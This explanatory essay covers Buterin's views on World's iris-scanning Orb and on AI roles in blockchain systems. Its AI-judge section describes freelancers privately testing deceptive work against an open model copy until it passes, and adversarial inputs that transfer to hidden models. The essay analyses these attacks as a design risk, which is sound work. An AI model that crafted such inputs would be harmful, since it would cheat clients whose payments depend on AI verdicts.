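# Vitalik Buterin on biometric proof of personhood and on AI in crypto systems

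## The Orb: privacy, inclusion and centralization

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist who co-founded Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single owner can rewrite it. Ethereum can also run programs, including smart contracts, which hold and move assets by fixed rules. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions and spends money through votes and smart contracts.

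In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (July 24, 2023), Buterin considered whether people should prove they are human by letting a machine scan their eyes. In a January 2024 essay, he considered where developers can safely use AI in blockchain systems. He revised or extended both in 2025 and 2026.

A proof-of-personhood system shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the system, ideally without revealing who that person is. It is meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one actor opens many accounts to pose as many people. Two cryptographic tools help keep such a system private. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so someone could prove they are on a membership list without revealing which name is theirs. Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute on data together without any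 of them seeing all of it.

Buterin wants proof of personhood because he expects money, central identity providers, closed communities or some mixture of them to dominate a world without it. Suppose a website lets its readers vote on which posts to show. If one person can pose as ten thousand, whoever can pay for the most accounts controls the vote, and that may be a hostile government. The site can charge for each account, but a price high enough to deter an attacker also shuts out poorer users. It can ask for a passport or a credit card, which works but greatly reduces users' privacy. Or its members can retreat into a small group where everyone knows everyone.

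### Registration and login

World, which OpenAI head Sam Altman co-founded as Worldcoin, is the most ambitious attempt at biometric proof of personhood. It issues a credential called World ID to people who have their irises scanned by the Orb, a chrome sphere. The company Tools for Humanity develops the Orb, and the Worldcoin Foundation (now the World Foundation) has been responsible for the data since the launch in July 2023.

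Registration starts in World's app, which creates a private key that stays on the user's phone and a matching public key. The user then visits an Orb and holds up a QR code containing the public key while the Orb photographs their eyes. Software in the Orb checks that a real person is present and is not wearing a contact lens with a faked iris pattern, according to the Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), which inspected the project's German offices in September 2023. These checks use machine-learned classifiers, so World already relies on AI to determine who is human.

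The Orb then turns the image of each iris into an iris code, a string of 12,800 zeros and ones (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024, *Large-Scale MPC*). Buterin calls it an iris hash, but it differs from an ordinary cryptographic hash, which changes beyond recognition when a single pixel changes. No two photographs of an eye are identical, so an ordinary hash couldn't match them. The Orb uses filters that record the texture of the iris more coarsely, so that only codes from the same eye come out similar.

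In the system that BayLDA inspected, the Orb signed the code and sent it to World's servers, which compared it with every code already on file. Each code comes with a mask that marks the usable bits, since eyelashes can hide part of the iris. The test takes the bits that both masks accept and computes:

distance = number of bits that differ ÷ number of bits compared

A distance below a fixed threshold means the eye is already in the system, and World rejects the registration. The servers repeat the comparison at 31 small rotations for each eye to avoid missing a match. If nothing matches, World keeps the code and writes the user's public key to a blockchain.

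Logging in later requires no iris scan. When a website requests proof, the user's phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that its owner holds the private key to one of the public keys on the list. This shows that a registered human is present without revealing which one. Scanning the same eye again does not reveal what its owner has done online. The proof does not hide the user's IP address, however, which can help identify a device, and BayLDA found that World received this address each time someone used the system.

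### Privacy

For Buterin, the worst leak would be a link between a person's identity and everything they do online, which the zero-knowledge proof prevents. The list of iris codes, stored on a central server in July 2023, poses a lesser problem. Anyone who scanned a person's eye, by force or in secret, could compute the code and check whether that person had a World ID. The codes might also carry traces of sex, ethnicity or illness. Buterin still judged that storing them was private enough, because any system that blocks second registrations has to recognise people it has seen before, and he thought the codes otherwise leak far less than a street camera picks up.

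He named two designs that would give more privacy. The first would store only error-correction bits, which could turn a new scan of the same iris back into the original code but would not be enough to recover the code without the eye. It would need better scans. If two scans of one iris reliably differed in under 10 percent of their bits, the system could publish at least five times less data. The second would keep the codes inside MPC, where only Orbs could query them, and only at a limited rate, so nobody could browse the registry. This would require a complicated protocol, and choosing the parties would be awkward.

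Molly White, a critic of the crypto industry, was less easily satisfied. In *Worldcoin*, published in her newsletter Citation Needed the week of the launch, she objected to World's description of an iris code as just a set of numbers, since the original photograph is also a set of numbers. She added that it was unclear what the codes revealed, that the project kept changing the algorithm, and that nobody can reset an iris like a password. White also noted, as Buterin had not, that World kept the original images of users who agreed to it, so that it could support them when the algorithm changed. Users who refused might have to find an Orb again or lose their verified status.

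White and Buterin had the same uncertainty about the iris codes but drew opposite conclusions from it. The stronger objection is to the stored images, because they contain all the information that the codes discard. Tools for Humanity now says that the Orb deletes all data after the check and that an encrypted copy stays on the user's device.

In December 2023, BayLDA told World that its protection of the codes was inadequate. In May 2024, World moved the codes to an MPC system and deleted the old database, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

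The method rests on secret sharing. In a basic version, software splits a number into three random-looking numbers that add up to it (in arithmetic that wraps around at 65,536, as a clock wraps around at twelve) and distributes the pieces so that no party can recover the original alone. The parties can still compute on the pieces, and Bloemen and colleagues worked out how to do so cheaply. For two strings of bits *a* and *b*, the number of differing bits is:

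Σaᵢ + Σbᵢ − 2Σaᵢbᵢ

Where both bits are 1, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and where only one is 1, it gives 1. Each party can compute its part of the two plain sums alone, so the parties need to exchange data only for the products, and the amount need not grow with the length of the code. For a search of a million codes, this cuts the traffic from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. The guarantee holds only if a majority of the parties are honest, and the basic protocol assumes that even a curious party follows the rules.

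The May 2024 system met those conditions poorly. According to BayLDA, its two parties were Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary and a subsidiary of the Foundation, and both used Amazon's cloud. Both still received each newcomer's complete iris code. Anyone who merged the two databases could have rebuilt every code in them, and the contracts between the companies set a penalty for doing so.

The security firm Least Authority noted in its audit, *World* (2024), that a second version raised the number of parties to three. In 2025 World handed the work to the engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a research center at UC Berkeley. Biometric Update reported that neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node. The new version no longer requires anyone to submit a whole iris code, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World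 ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025).

This is close to the stronger of Buterin's two designs, and it addresses much of White's worry about a central database. But the lookup remains, so someone who can bring a person before an Orb will still learn from a rejection that the person has registered.

BayLDA issued its orders in December 2024, after consulting the other European authorities concerned. It reprimanded the Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from July 24, 2023 to May 14, 2024, in breach of the security rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. World had asked users to consent to the scan and the first comparison, but claimed a "legitimate interest" in storing each code afterwards and checking newcomers against it. BayLDA rejected that legal basis and required explicit consent for the storage and later comparisons too. It ordered the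 Foundation to delete the codes and MPC shares that its European operation had collected up to that month, and to give users a way to erase their data. The Foundation also had to stop the later comparisons until it had fixed both consent and erasure.

According to BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024), the orders would become binding only once the decision was final, and the company said it would appeal. The company had already suspended its activities in some EU countries while other authorities pursued their own proceedings.

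The Foundation answered that iris codes are not personal data because no name or World ID is attached to them and they are used to show that someone is unique, not to identify them. It added that it could no longer recombine the shares after the move to MPC. BayLDA countered that merging the shares gives back the full code.

If users can delete their iris codes, someone banned from a website could delete theirs, register again and return under a new ID. To guarantee one ID per person, the system must keep a record that users cannot delete, but BayLDA says they must be able to delete it. Better cryptography does not resolve this conflict, because using a share of an iris code to block a second registration still serves the purpose for which BayLDA requires consent. BayLDA left open whether MPC meets the law's security standard, and its decision predates the 2025 system.

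World's face checks also raise privacy concerns. According to World, Face Auth compares faces on the user's phone. But *BioBind* (2026), a research paper on biometric registration, describes a draft World specification that was still in beta on October 31, 2026. Under the draft, a closed matching engine would run in a cloud enclave, a sealed-off part of a server. The enclave would receive the raw biometrics and sign the result. Bloemen and colleagues note that attackers regularly break the guarantees of this general class of hardware. If World adopts the draft, it will protect users' iris codes better than their faces.

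### Inclusion

People must visit an Orb in person to get a verified World ID. Buterin compared the few hundred Orbs that existed in July 2023 with billions of smartphones, and doubted that even much larger production would put an Orb within five kilometres of everyone. White put the number at 346, or one for every 23 million people. World's plan for 1,500 would still have meant only one for every 5.3 million. More Orbs would not help the third or so of the world's people who had no smartphone, or those who lack a machine-readable iris because of birth defects, surgery or disease.

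Buterin defended the Orb by arguing that the alternatives can be worse. In social-graph-based verification, verified people vouch for newcomers. This needs no special device, but it shuts out anyone who doesn't know a member, and it can easily stay within one community in one country. An Orb can verify a complete stranger. He also cited Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which relied on biometrics as the only quick way to enrol a vast population without masses of duplicates. Aadhaar shows that biometrics can reach that scale, though it had state backing.

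World's totals since then can mix people who have the app with people who have visited an Orb. In April 2025 World counted 26.1 million World IDs, but only 12.35 million belonged to Orb-verified people, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. In February 2026 Biometric Update reported nearly 40 million app users and over 17 million verified humans. Two months later Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gave a company figure of 17.9 million sign-ups, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America.

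White had mocked Altman's boast of one sign-up every eight seconds by calculating that World would not finish registering humanity until the year 4051. World has actually grown faster, from the two million people it claimed at launch to 17.9 million, or about one new person every five and a half seconds. That total is still only about one human in 450, and registering the rest at the same rate would take more than a thousand years. The app has spread much more easily than the Orb. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reported that World opened downloads in those countries in October 2026, but that its Proof of Human credential still required an Orb.

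A large user count also reveals little about why people joined. New users in 2023 received 25 of World's tokens, worth about $59 at the time. Where the payment is worth several days' wages, a queue at the Orb is weak evidence that people want a World ID. White pointed to press investigations from 2022 which found that World had tested its recruitment in low-income communities, on people who did not always understand what they were agreeing to. In February 2026 a digital rights activist complained in Biometric Update that World's success in Latin America rests on dubious grounds.

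World is now seeking a different public by placing more Orbs in stores in Japan and the United States, and the video service Zoom is adopting its badge for verified humans. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck have also signed up and will keep Orbs in their offices to register employees. In 2023, one of World's investors told critics that anyone who disliked the scan could decline it. White replied that optional biometrics tend not to stay optional once something important depends on them, citing HIV patients in India who found they had to submit their Aadhaar number to get treatment. An employee whose firm has an Orb in the office may find it harder to decline than a passer-by in a shopping centre.

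### Centralization

According to Buterin, the hardware that makes World's privacy fairly good also makes the system hard to decentralize. An Orb can examine an eye on the spot and release only a code, while Proof of Humanity, a rival system that works with ordinary phones, has to publish a video of every member so that others can challenge fakes. But somebody has to build the Orb, and everyone else has to trust the builder. Cypherpunks look to cryptography to protect people from states and companies, and Buterin, writing as one, concluded that "we have to trade off one deeply-held cypherpunk value against another."

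World's servers receive a code, never an image of the eye, and rely on the Orb's signature as evidence that the code came from a living person. A dishonest manufacturer could build a device that signs made-up codes. Because an invented code resembles nothing on file, it passes the uniqueness check, so the manufacturer can create any number of fake people, each able to vote or collect tokens. MPC does not prevent this, since the nodes compare whatever codes a trusted Orb has signed. It may even make the fraud harder to detect, because outsiders can no longer search the registry for suspicious runs of codes.

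World proposed regular audits to check that Orbs match their specifications and that nobody has tampered with them. Buterin compared this to the international inspection of nuclear sites, and hoped that even a very imperfect audit regime would greatly reduce the number of fake Orbs. World also wanted other organisations to make Orbs, with a DAO to approve them. That would end the monopoly, but users would have to trust more manufacturers, and a single bad one could create as many fake identities as a bad monopolist could.

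As a further safeguard, Buterin proposed that each World ID carry a trace of the Orb's manufacturer, and ideally of the individual Orb. The trace could stay private on the holder's phone as long as the holder could prove it on demand. If an Orb turned out to be corrupt, or a government had used it to register people by force, the system could disable every ID that came from it.

White doubted that the audits could keep up with the number of Orbs needed for billions of registrations. A corrupt Orb could register fake people and collect tokens for them. World could revoke the Orb to stop it from creating more, but nobody could reverse the payments already made. She was equally sceptical of the promise to decentralize later, which crypto projects often make and few keep.

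The record so far supports White on manufacturing. In 2023 Tools for Humanity was the only maker of Orbs. World announced in October 2024 that anyone could rent or buy one, according to Biometric Update, and the financial firms will now host their own. These arrangements let more parties run Orbs, and the 2025 system spread custody of the iris codes more widely. None of these changes adds a second manufacturer, so users still depend on the one that worried Buterin.

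Progress toward openness has also been partial. Buterin noted in 2023 that the Orb's hardware specifications were public and that more source code was due to follow, under a licence that would become fully open only after four years. In October 2026 World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Nusca's newsletter that "Everything is open source and auditable," but Tools for Humanity claims only that much of the Orb is open source. In its dispute with BayLDA in 2024, the Foundation defended the privacy of iris codes partly by arguing that the algorithm behind them was proprietary, so outsiders could not reproduce a code from a photograph. That defence depends on keeping the algorithm closed to people who want to audit it. Publishing all the code would still not be enough, because a user looking into an Orb cannot tell whether the device is running it. Buterin wanted inspectors to address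 that problem.

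## One identity per person: sale, coercion and pseudonyms

Even an Orb that works as intended confirms only that a living person stood in front of it, and someone else may control the resulting ID. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Buterin described several ways this could happen. A person can register with a buyer's QR code in exchange for cash, which puts the buyer's key on the list. Or they can keep their own key but rent out the account. A hacker can steal the key from a phone. A government can make people register with its own code, perhaps without their knowledge, by hiding Orbs in passport booths.

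People already seemed to be selling their identities in 2023. World and Proof of Humanity were seeing few deepfake attacks, which Buterin explained by saying that attackers could hire low-wage workers to sign up instead. Most people had never heard of proof of personhood and would hold up a stranger's QR code for $30.

### Re-registration

Buterin's remedy for sales was to let people register again, which would cancel their earlier ID. A buyer then has little reason to pay, because the seller can go back to an Orb the next day and make the purchase worthless. Re-registration also helps someone whose phone has been hacked. But it works only if sellers know about it and can easily reach an Orb. Buterin thought World's token could help, since regular payments give people a reason to reclaim an ID they have sold. But Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that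 Kenya's High Court and the Philippine privacy commission found in 2025 that token rewards had undermined users' consent.

Re-registration doesn't prevent renting, because the owner never gives up the ID. Renting out the right to collect a day's tokens is harmless, since that right is worth exactly a day's tokens, but renting out a vote is not. A voting system called MACI lets people secretly replace a vote they have already cast, so a briber can't be sure of getting what they paid for. This fails if the person registered with the briber's key, because then only the briber can replace the vote. Buterin suggested running whole applications inside multi-party computation (MPC), so that nobody could prove to a briber what they had done, or having four randomly chosen local people help with each registration.

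Governments can exploit re-registration. A state can scan people at every checkpoint, replace their IDs each time and ban the independent Orbs they would need to recover them. Buterin doubted that any design could prevent this, and aimed to make it conspicuous instead. For example, if registrants had to say aloud that they knew they could re-register, officials couldn't scan them in secret.

World tries to prevent sales by checking faces. According to a copy of its white paper in World DAO's *Building blocks*, credentials must be hard to transfer, partly to protect people who may not understand what they are selling. The user's phone compares a selfie with the picture the Orb took, so a buyer with a different face fails the check. The check helps only when an app requests it, and a seller can still pass it for the buyer by being present when needed.

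BrightID, a social-graph system, replied to Buterin that re-registration creates a new problem. If a new scan always cancels the old ID, a thief who has captured someone's irises with a fake Orb might be able to take over or cancel that person's account repeatedly. If a new scan doesn't always cancel the old ID, somebody has to decide who the rightful owner is. The thief would still have to fool a real Orb, but a dishonest Orb operator could more simply pretend to help a newcomer and keep the account.

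BrightID users who have sold or lost an account can go back to the person who verified them, who cancels it and approves a new one. To discourage renting, a related service called Unitap lets each person claim only a few of the tokens on offer. Someone who could claim $100 in ordinary tokens has no financial reason to claim a voting token instead for a buyer who would pay $100, but does if a briber offers $150. BrightID also conceded that its main challenge was the one Buterin had named, that newcomers need to know an existing member.

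### Paid puppets on Idena

Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found in *Compressed to 0* that a few operators had taken over much of Idena, even though it had largely kept out bots and discouraged the sale of accounts. Idena is a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give each human one vote and one share of the rewards. Instead of using a scanner, it has all its users log on at the same moment every one to three weeks and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes, which makes it hard for one person to maintain more than one account. Idena also locked away a fifth of each account's earnings. The seller of an account could withdraw this money after the sale, which would destroy the account, so buying one was risky.

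Operators instead paid people in local currency to solve the puzzles and kept control of the keys, sometimes by handing out modified software that hid the keys from participants. One Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 people this way. The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes' work, or $56 an hour, while median wages were around $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator could therefore pay well by local standards and still keep most of the reward.

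In March 2021, Idena tried to make these pools visible by letting accounts formally delegate to an operator, which also made pools cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts running on their own fell from 62 to 27 percent. By the end, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of all accounts and decided how about 48 percent of the rewards were distributed. Three of them had about 19 percent of the accounts and 24 percent of the rewards.

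The researchers inferred this control from transactions, such as many accounts in a pool acting at once and sending everything they had to the operator. Some participants may have handed over their keys willingly, to save themselves trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt this was common, because so many willing customers should have left a trail of advertisements and complaints. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. Voting held up better than the rewards because accounts gave up their votes when they delegated. In May 2022, large pools held 61 percent of accounts but only about 2.4 percent of votes.

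World scans people once, while Idena checks them every few weeks, so operators have less of a standing workforce to organise on World. But the Idena study gives reason to doubt that re-registration would work. Participants who earn more than the local wage have little reason to cancel the arrangement, and those who don't know what a key is won't think to do so.

### Starting with biometrics

In 2023 Buterin compared the available systems in a table, and none did well on everything. In the table, "ordinary hardware" refers to phone-based systems like Proof of Humanity, and "special hardware" refers to the Orb.

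| | Social graph | Biometrics, ordinary hardware | Biometrics, special hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high |
| Accessibility | Fairly low | High | Medium |
| Decentralization | Fairly high | Fairly high | Fairly low |
| Resistance to fake people | High, if done well | Low | Medium |

Social graphs protect privacy poorly because they tend to expose who knows whom. Buterin also worried that rich, well-connected people could collect several IDs from their friends, and that most members would be too lazy to vouch for anyone, so the system would fall back on government documents. He expected biometrics on ordinary hardware to work for only another year or two before fakes became too good.

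His plan was to combine the three. A social graph that starts with a few hundred friends of the founders will miss large parts of the world, or admit communities that none of its members can check. One that starts with tens of millions of people who already have biometric IDs "could actually work," he wrote, and could take over more of the verification as its algorithms improved. World has since grown close to the scale he had in mind for the first stage.

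### The trouble with a limit of one

Two years later, Buterin instead attributed most of the risk to trying to give each person exactly one identity. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (June 28, 2025; ZK stands for zero-knowledge), he compared World ID with systems in which people scan their passport's chip and then prove facts about it without revealing the rest. Because both have this goal, he found their risks much the same.

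In both designs, the user's phone holds a secret number, *s*, and a public registry holds H(*s*), a hash that nobody can turn back into *s*. To join an app, the phone computes H(*s*, app name) and proves that some entry in the registry was made from the same *s*. This second hash differs from app to app, so two apps can't use it to link their records of a user. Within one app it is always the same, so each person can have only one account there. World ID can also add a session number, which keeps a person's separate actions within an app from being linked, but Buterin expected most apps to choose the simpler version.

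A strict one-per-person ID makes it hard to keep a pseudonym. Today an ordinary person can open about five Google accounts, and plenty of people have one social media profile for the public and another for friends. Apps could still let each person open several profiles under a strict ID, as Buterin had suggested in 2023. By 2025 he assumed they wouldn't, because developers tend to choose what suits their business. People might then have less practical anonymity than they get from an email login, even if the cryptography is flawless.

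Others can also demand the secret number, *s*. Anyone who obtains it can compute the person's ID for every app and look up everything they have done. Buterin pointed out that the United States had begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that employers could easily make similar demands. An app could take part in computing each ID through MPC, so that users couldn't reveal their accounts without its cooperation. But then somebody would have to run the app's part of the computation, so the app couldn't be just a smart contract on a blockchain.

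In February 2026, Biometric Update's *World ID Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots* quoted a speaker who said that the US Department of Homeland Security had sent platforms hundreds of subpoenas for the identities behind accounts that may have criticised the government. A zero-knowledge ID would help because the platform would have no name to hand over. It offers much less protection if officials go directly to the user.

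A strict limit of one identity per person also makes mistakes more serious, and cryptography that hides who people are doesn't prevent them. Passports exclude stateless people and give dual citizens two identities. Iris scans can fail after an eye injury. A hostile intelligence agency could print millions of passports, and Buterin thought somebody might grow body parts to farm biometric IDs if they became valuable enough.

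### Why N identities should cost N²

The traditional cypherpunk alternative is to charge for accounts instead of verifying identity. The forum Something Awful did this with a $10 fee, which users lost if the moderators banned them. Buterin thinks a fee is enough for many purposes, but not for votes or for services that should reach everyone, such as a small allowance of free transactions.

To see why votes are different, suppose Alice has ten times Bob's resources. If votes have a fixed price, she can buy ten times as many. She also has ten times as much at stake in the result, so each vote is worth ten times as much to her. Her votes bring her 10 × 10 = 100 times the benefit that Bob gets from his. The benefit of N identities grows as N², but at a fixed price the cost grows only as N, so larger buyers get more benefit for their money. Buterin's ideal is to make the cost grow as N² too.

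If N identities cost N² dollars in total, the first would cost $1 and five would cost $25. The price of the Nth alone would be N² − (N − 1)² = 2N − 1 dollars, so the fifth would cost $9. Someone who wants a few pseudonyms can afford that. An attacker who wants 10,000 identities would have to pay $100 million, compared with $10,000 at a flat price of $1 each.

But somebody has to know which identities belong to the same person. If 10,000 accounts seem to belong to 10,000 strangers, each costs $1. An attacker who hires 10,000 real people at $30 a scan pays $300,000, far less than $100 million, and the Idena operators worked in roughly this way. A strict registry could secretly count each person's identities and charge accordingly, but it would then rely on a one-per-person system, and governments could demand its records.

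Buterin acknowledged that his ideal would be hard to achieve, and a recent prototype from IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, supports that view. IPTF cites his N² rule but asks for a refundable deposit of 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) per identity, however many a person has. Ten identities therefore require a total deposit of 1 ETH, instead of the 10 ETH required under the N² rule. The prototype also accepts each passport, email account or other credential only once, so the number of identities a person can get depends mostly on how many credentials they have.

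### Pluralistic identity

Buterin's practical answer is what he calls pluralistic identity, in which no single issuer dominates. It comes in an explicit and an implicit form.

Explicit pluralistic identity is based on the social graph, as in the live project Circles. Someone using a pseudonym can earn a reputation in their community like anyone else. Zero-knowledge proofs can help them establish a new pseudonym. For instance, they might prove that they hold a certain amount of cryptocurrency without revealing which account it is in.

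Implicit pluralistic identity is roughly what the internet has now. People log in with Google, Twitter, a passport or something else, and most apps accept several of these because they would lose users otherwise. Each additional kind of ID is harder to get than the last, so the effort of getting N of them rises even faster than N². Someone with damaged eyes can use a passport, and a stateless person can probably find some other proof. No official can be sure of having seen all of a person's IDs, because there is no standard set. Buterin thinks even a generous fixed limit would remove this protection, because if everyone knew that each person had five identities, a government could demand all five.

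All of this depends on several forms of ID being in use. If one form gets close to 100 percent of the market, apps can require it for login, and each person again has only one identity. Buterin called this the biggest risk from ID systems that try too hard to be universal.

His views had changed less than this might suggest. He had mentioned "N accounts for $N²" in passing in 2023, and Ohlhaver and colleagues quote a 2019 post in which he already thought that stopping people from having several identities could be harmful. But in 2023 he treated the Orb's firm limit partly as an advantage, since it gave the rich no more IDs than the poor, and he spent most of his essay on the Orb's own weaknesses. By 2025 he objected to the limit itself. He still wanted something better than money for keeping out fake accounts, and hoped that biometric IDs would provide the first members of a worldwide social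 graph. In 2023 he had worried that well-connected people could gather more identities than others in such a graph, and in 2025 he did not say how to prevent this.

The strongest case for a limit of one is voting. Evin McMullen runs Billions Network, which sells a rival kind of digital ID. McMullen mostly agrees with Buterin but, in *Does digital ID have risks even if it’s ZK-wrapped?*, a reply under the same title, grants that one identity per person "might make sense for voting or preventing bots." Buterin argues that a voting system needs only some measure of how coordinated its voters are. That may be enough for likes on a social network, but citizens are supposed to have equal votes in an election. A rule that lets anyone buy five votes for $25 is therefore unfair, even if buying enough votes to swing the result would be too expensive. An electoral roll can enforce equal votes without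 the harm Buterin describes, as long as it covers one electorate and nobody has to use it to log in to anything else.

### World ID at work

World seems not to have answered the 2025 essay publicly, although Buterin thanked members of its team for discussing it with him. The closest it has come to an answer is World ID 4.0, from April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes accounts that users can recover and move between devices. Each check uses a single-use token so that services can't track people by comparing records, which makes hidden tracking harder but doesn't stop an employer from asking to see what is on someone's phone.

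World paired the new version with an effort to sell to businesses. Apps will pay World a fee for each user it verifies, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. The electronic signature company Docusign is offering World ID as a premium feature, and the dating app Tinder has extended its support from Japan to the United States. Tinder says a check that used to take half an hour now takes two minutes.

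Zoom's version became generally available to business customers on October 18, 2026. According to Torpey, software compares the Orb's picture of a person with a new selfie and with video from the call. If all three match, a badge appears beside the person's face. One check lasts for 24 hours, or up to 30 days if the employer prefers. World launched the service as part of a package for banks, but no bank has been named as a customer. Some early partners have also invested in the project, so their interest is weak evidence of demand from other firms. Pantera Capital led a $52 million sale of World's tokens in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*), and Bain Capital's crypto arm took part.

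World ID's share of any world market is far below 100 percent, but it is 100 percent within a company that requires the badge on every call. That requirement, together with an Orb in the office, is the employer pressure that Buterin feared, though so far the aim is to get people to enrol, not to make them reveal their other accounts.

These customers also don't seem to need a limit of one ID per person. A bank worried about deepfakes wants to know that the right person is on the call, and it doesn't matter if that person has a second World ID. The same is true of a signature on a contract. These customers' needs therefore support Buterin's view that much of the demand for proof of personhood could be met without strict uniqueness.

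Having several identities protects people only if others can't connect them, and AI is making them easier to connect. Buterin noted in 2025 that 33 bits of information can single out one person on Earth, since halving eight billion people 33 times leaves about one. Word choice, posting times and favourite topics all supply some of those bits. He had published anonymously by writing in another language and having an AI model on his own computer translate the text into English. In July 2026, AI-assisted analysis identified an anonymous contribution of his in a challenge. Buterin may be unusually easy to recognise because he has published far more than most people, so the result doesn't show how well the same methods would work on someone who rarely posts. It still supports his argument for making new identities easy to get, since a person whose pseudonym is exposed will need another. It also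 shows that pseudonyms may not stay secret even if an ID system allows an unlimited number of them.

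## AI as a judge

In his January 2024 essay, *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, Buterin treats a blockchain system as a game with rules, players and something to win. He sorts the uses of AI by the AI's role in that game and rates each one.

| Role of the AI | Buterin's rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Highest viability | A bot that trades on price differences between exchanges |
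| Interface | High potential, but with risks | A wallet that warns its user of a scam before they approve a payment |
| Rules | Tread very carefully | A contract that pays a freelancer if an AI finds the work acceptable |
| Objective | Longer-term but intriguing | A shared, encrypted AI that the system exists to build and run |

The ratings roughly track what happens when somebody tricks the AI. A tricked trading bot loses its owner's money, and rival bots can profit by correcting the price. A wallet assistant that misses a scam harms its user, and scammers can install the same wallet to test which scams get through. When an AI is part of the rules, its output is the decision, so a wrong answer can misdirect money without anyone else checking it.

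### The open-or-closed dilemma

Suppose a client wants a manual translated and locks $1,000 in a smart contract. A freelancer uploads the translation, and an AI model reads it. If the model outputs "acceptable", the contract pays the freelancer; otherwise, it refunds the client. The contract needs an AI because no simple rule can distinguish a good translation from a bad one.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, comes close to this example. The client puts the payment in escrow, the provider submits the work, and a single evaluator alone may mark the job completed. Ethernal, a blockchain software company, notes that the standard has no arbitration or dispute resolution and leaves these to the evaluator or to other software. In one trial, an evaluator marked a job complete without enough confidence in its assessment. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion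 thread pointed out that the evaluator had no way to abstain and could only give a verdict or let the job expire and take a penalty.

Buterin argues that AI judges fail whether the model is open or closed. If it is closed and runs on a company's servers, a client and a freelancer in a dispute cannot check what it does. The company could swap in another model or favour a regular customer. The client and freelancer might as well ask the company to decide, and people use blockchains to avoid depending on a central operator.

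If the model is open, anyone can check it, but the freelancer can also download a copy and privately test deceptive versions of a worthless translation until the copy accepts one. The contract runs the same model, so it will accept that version too. People can also fool human judges, but they can't test their attempts on a copy of the judge first.

### Hiding the model

Cryptography might help, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden model ran correctly. The operator would publish a hash of the model, which fixes the version without revealing it. Each verdict would come with a proof that the model with that hash produced it from the translation. Another proof could show that the operator trained the model in a reasonable way on reasonable data. The freelancer would have no copy of the model to practise on, and the operator couldn't secretly change it. Buterin usually recommends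 this kind of solution, but here he raised two objections.

One problem was the extra computation that proofs require. Most of the work in running an AI model is matrix multiplication, and in 2024 he cited an overhead of less than 4 times for proving it. The non-linear steps between the multiplications take much less work to run, but proving them took about 200 times as much computation as running them. He expected research to reduce this second overhead, and thought the total was already surprisingly low.

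Proofs for language models are still slow. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on other ways to check AI outputs, cites a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for a 7-billion-parameter model. A specialised system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to commit to it. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, and the commitments would take another 23.

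By October 2026 proving had become considerably faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which presents a system mainly for proving how a model was trained, reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token pass through models with somewhat over a billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. An ordinary pass of that size takes well under a second on a modern AI chip, so proving one still takes more than a hundred times as long. Buterin was right about the bottleneck, since on the smaller models a single non-linear step, softmax, accounts for 56 to 64 percent of the proving time.

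A judge can give its verdict in one word, so the 18-day figure is too pessimistic for the freelancer's contract. But the judge also has to read the work. The softmax step uses a grid with a row and a column for every token, so a text ten times as long needs a grid a hundred times as large. If proving time grows in proportion to the grid, softmax alone would take 40 minutes to an hour for a translation of nearly 4,000 words, even on one of the small models. A freelancer could wait that long to be paid, but models this small are poor judges. Stronger ones often write out their reasoning first, which lengthens the text the proof has to cover.

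Much faster methods exist, but they give up some of the secrecy. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds and lets a client check it in 12, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to produce a proof. The faster protocol reveals the values and model weights along a path through the network. It could help a customer check that a provider ran the promised model, but it's less suitable for a judge whose weights have to stay secret.

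*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview from November, still calls generating proofs the bottleneck, although anyone can check a finished proof in seconds or less. CryptoSlate lists such proofs among several possible ways to support an evaluator's decision under the new Ethereum standard, and says none has been settled on yet.

Even a proof that added no overhead would show only that the right model ran, not that its verdict was sound. Buterin also objected that people can fool hidden models, because an input that fools one model often fools others. Gluch explores the reasons for this in *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, under adversarial testing conditions, leading AI judges performed on average no better than a coin flip when people checked their verdicts. Those judges assessed whether other models' answers were unsafe,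 so the result may not apply to translations.

### Query limits and the Orb

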